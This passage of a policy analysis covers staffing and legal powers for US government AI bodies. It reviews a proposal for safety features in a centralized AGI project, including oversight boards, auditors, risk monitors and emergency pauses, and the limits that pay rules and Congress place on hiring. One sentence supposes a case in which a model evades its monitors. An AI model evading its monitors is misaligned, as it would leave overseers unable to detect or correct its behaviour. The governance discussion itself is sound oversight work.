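Aschenbrenner also assumes that the researchers would join. He expects AI to look so powerful by then that the country would be in something like a wartime mood. The physicists who moved to Los Alamos in 1943 show that scientists can be recruited in such a mood, but they were fighting Nazi Germany, and many knew refugees from it. AI researchers disagree about whether racing China is wise. Some would resign rather than join, and those most worried about safety might be among them.

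*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), covers ways to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.) Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. The project's safety staff would have a team for each main line of research, and an internal audit team and a separate group of risk monitors would check the safety staff. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

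These protections are sensible, but they make staffing harder. Board members, auditors and monitors all need to understand frontier models, and they can't do their jobs properly if they are also building the models. They would come from the same small group that the project wants for its research. If the project filled its training team first, nobody suitable might be left to check its work.

Her plan for dissent has a related difficulty, which is that anonymity is hard to provide when few people are cleared. A researcher with a safety concern could stay anonymous by having someone else present it, and the project would have to resolve the disagreement rather than just record it. She also suggests broadening the law to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which would help an evaluator whose fears turn out to be wrong. If only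 six cleared people understand how a model evades its monitors, the director can guess who complained, so the legal protection and an independent board matter more than anonymity.

### Whether Congress could simply change the rules

The best argument against choosing an agency by its talent rules is that Congress can rewrite them, while an agency's mission and legal powers are much harder to change. One paragraph in a bill could give CAISSI the right to pay 100 people $400,000, but legislation wouldn't make companies comfortable showing unreleased models to the NSA, or give NIST the weapons knowledge that Livermore has built up since 1952. If Congress will have to change some rules anyway, it makes more sense to choose the agency best suited to the job and then fix the pay.

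The British institute partly supports this view. It assembled an excellent staff but began with no legal power to make companies provide a model, so it depended on their cooperation. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, argues that even British levels of funding might not give CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, the authority to do its job, because the office's present responsibilities are not written into law.

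One reply is that changing the rules takes a long time. Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security's special pay system for cyber staff in December 2014, and the department opened it in November 2021. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that date.

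New powers also need funding. When Congress raised the SEC's pay ceiling in 2002, the president's next budget request left out the funds for the raises. The House bill's $20 million is only an authorization, so Congress would have to provide the money separately and could provide less or none. A lead agency that needed its first 100 testers in 2027 would have to hire most of them under its current rules and budget.

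But some rules can change faster. OPM took four months to rewrite the rules on critical pay, and the president could let agencies hire permanent residents for unclassified AI work by amending one executive order. Legal powers also aren't always harder to move than hiring rules. Trump's June order gave the NSA's director a new role in overseeing frontier models without an act of Congress. But compelling a company to submit a model for testing would normally require a law, and the same law could set the regulator's salaries.

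An obstacle that a president can remove within months is therefore a poor reason to reject an agency. The 800-post limit on critical pay, the small number of expert posts at NIST and the size of CAISI's budget are better reasons, because only Congress can change them. These obstacles are serious for the testing body, but a few dozen special posts and perhaps $50 million more a year would remove most of them. The development project would need a new pay system, clearances for hundreds of people who have never had one, and some arrangement for the noncitizens already doing the work. Congress could make those changes too, but probably not in the same bill, and not within the project's first year.
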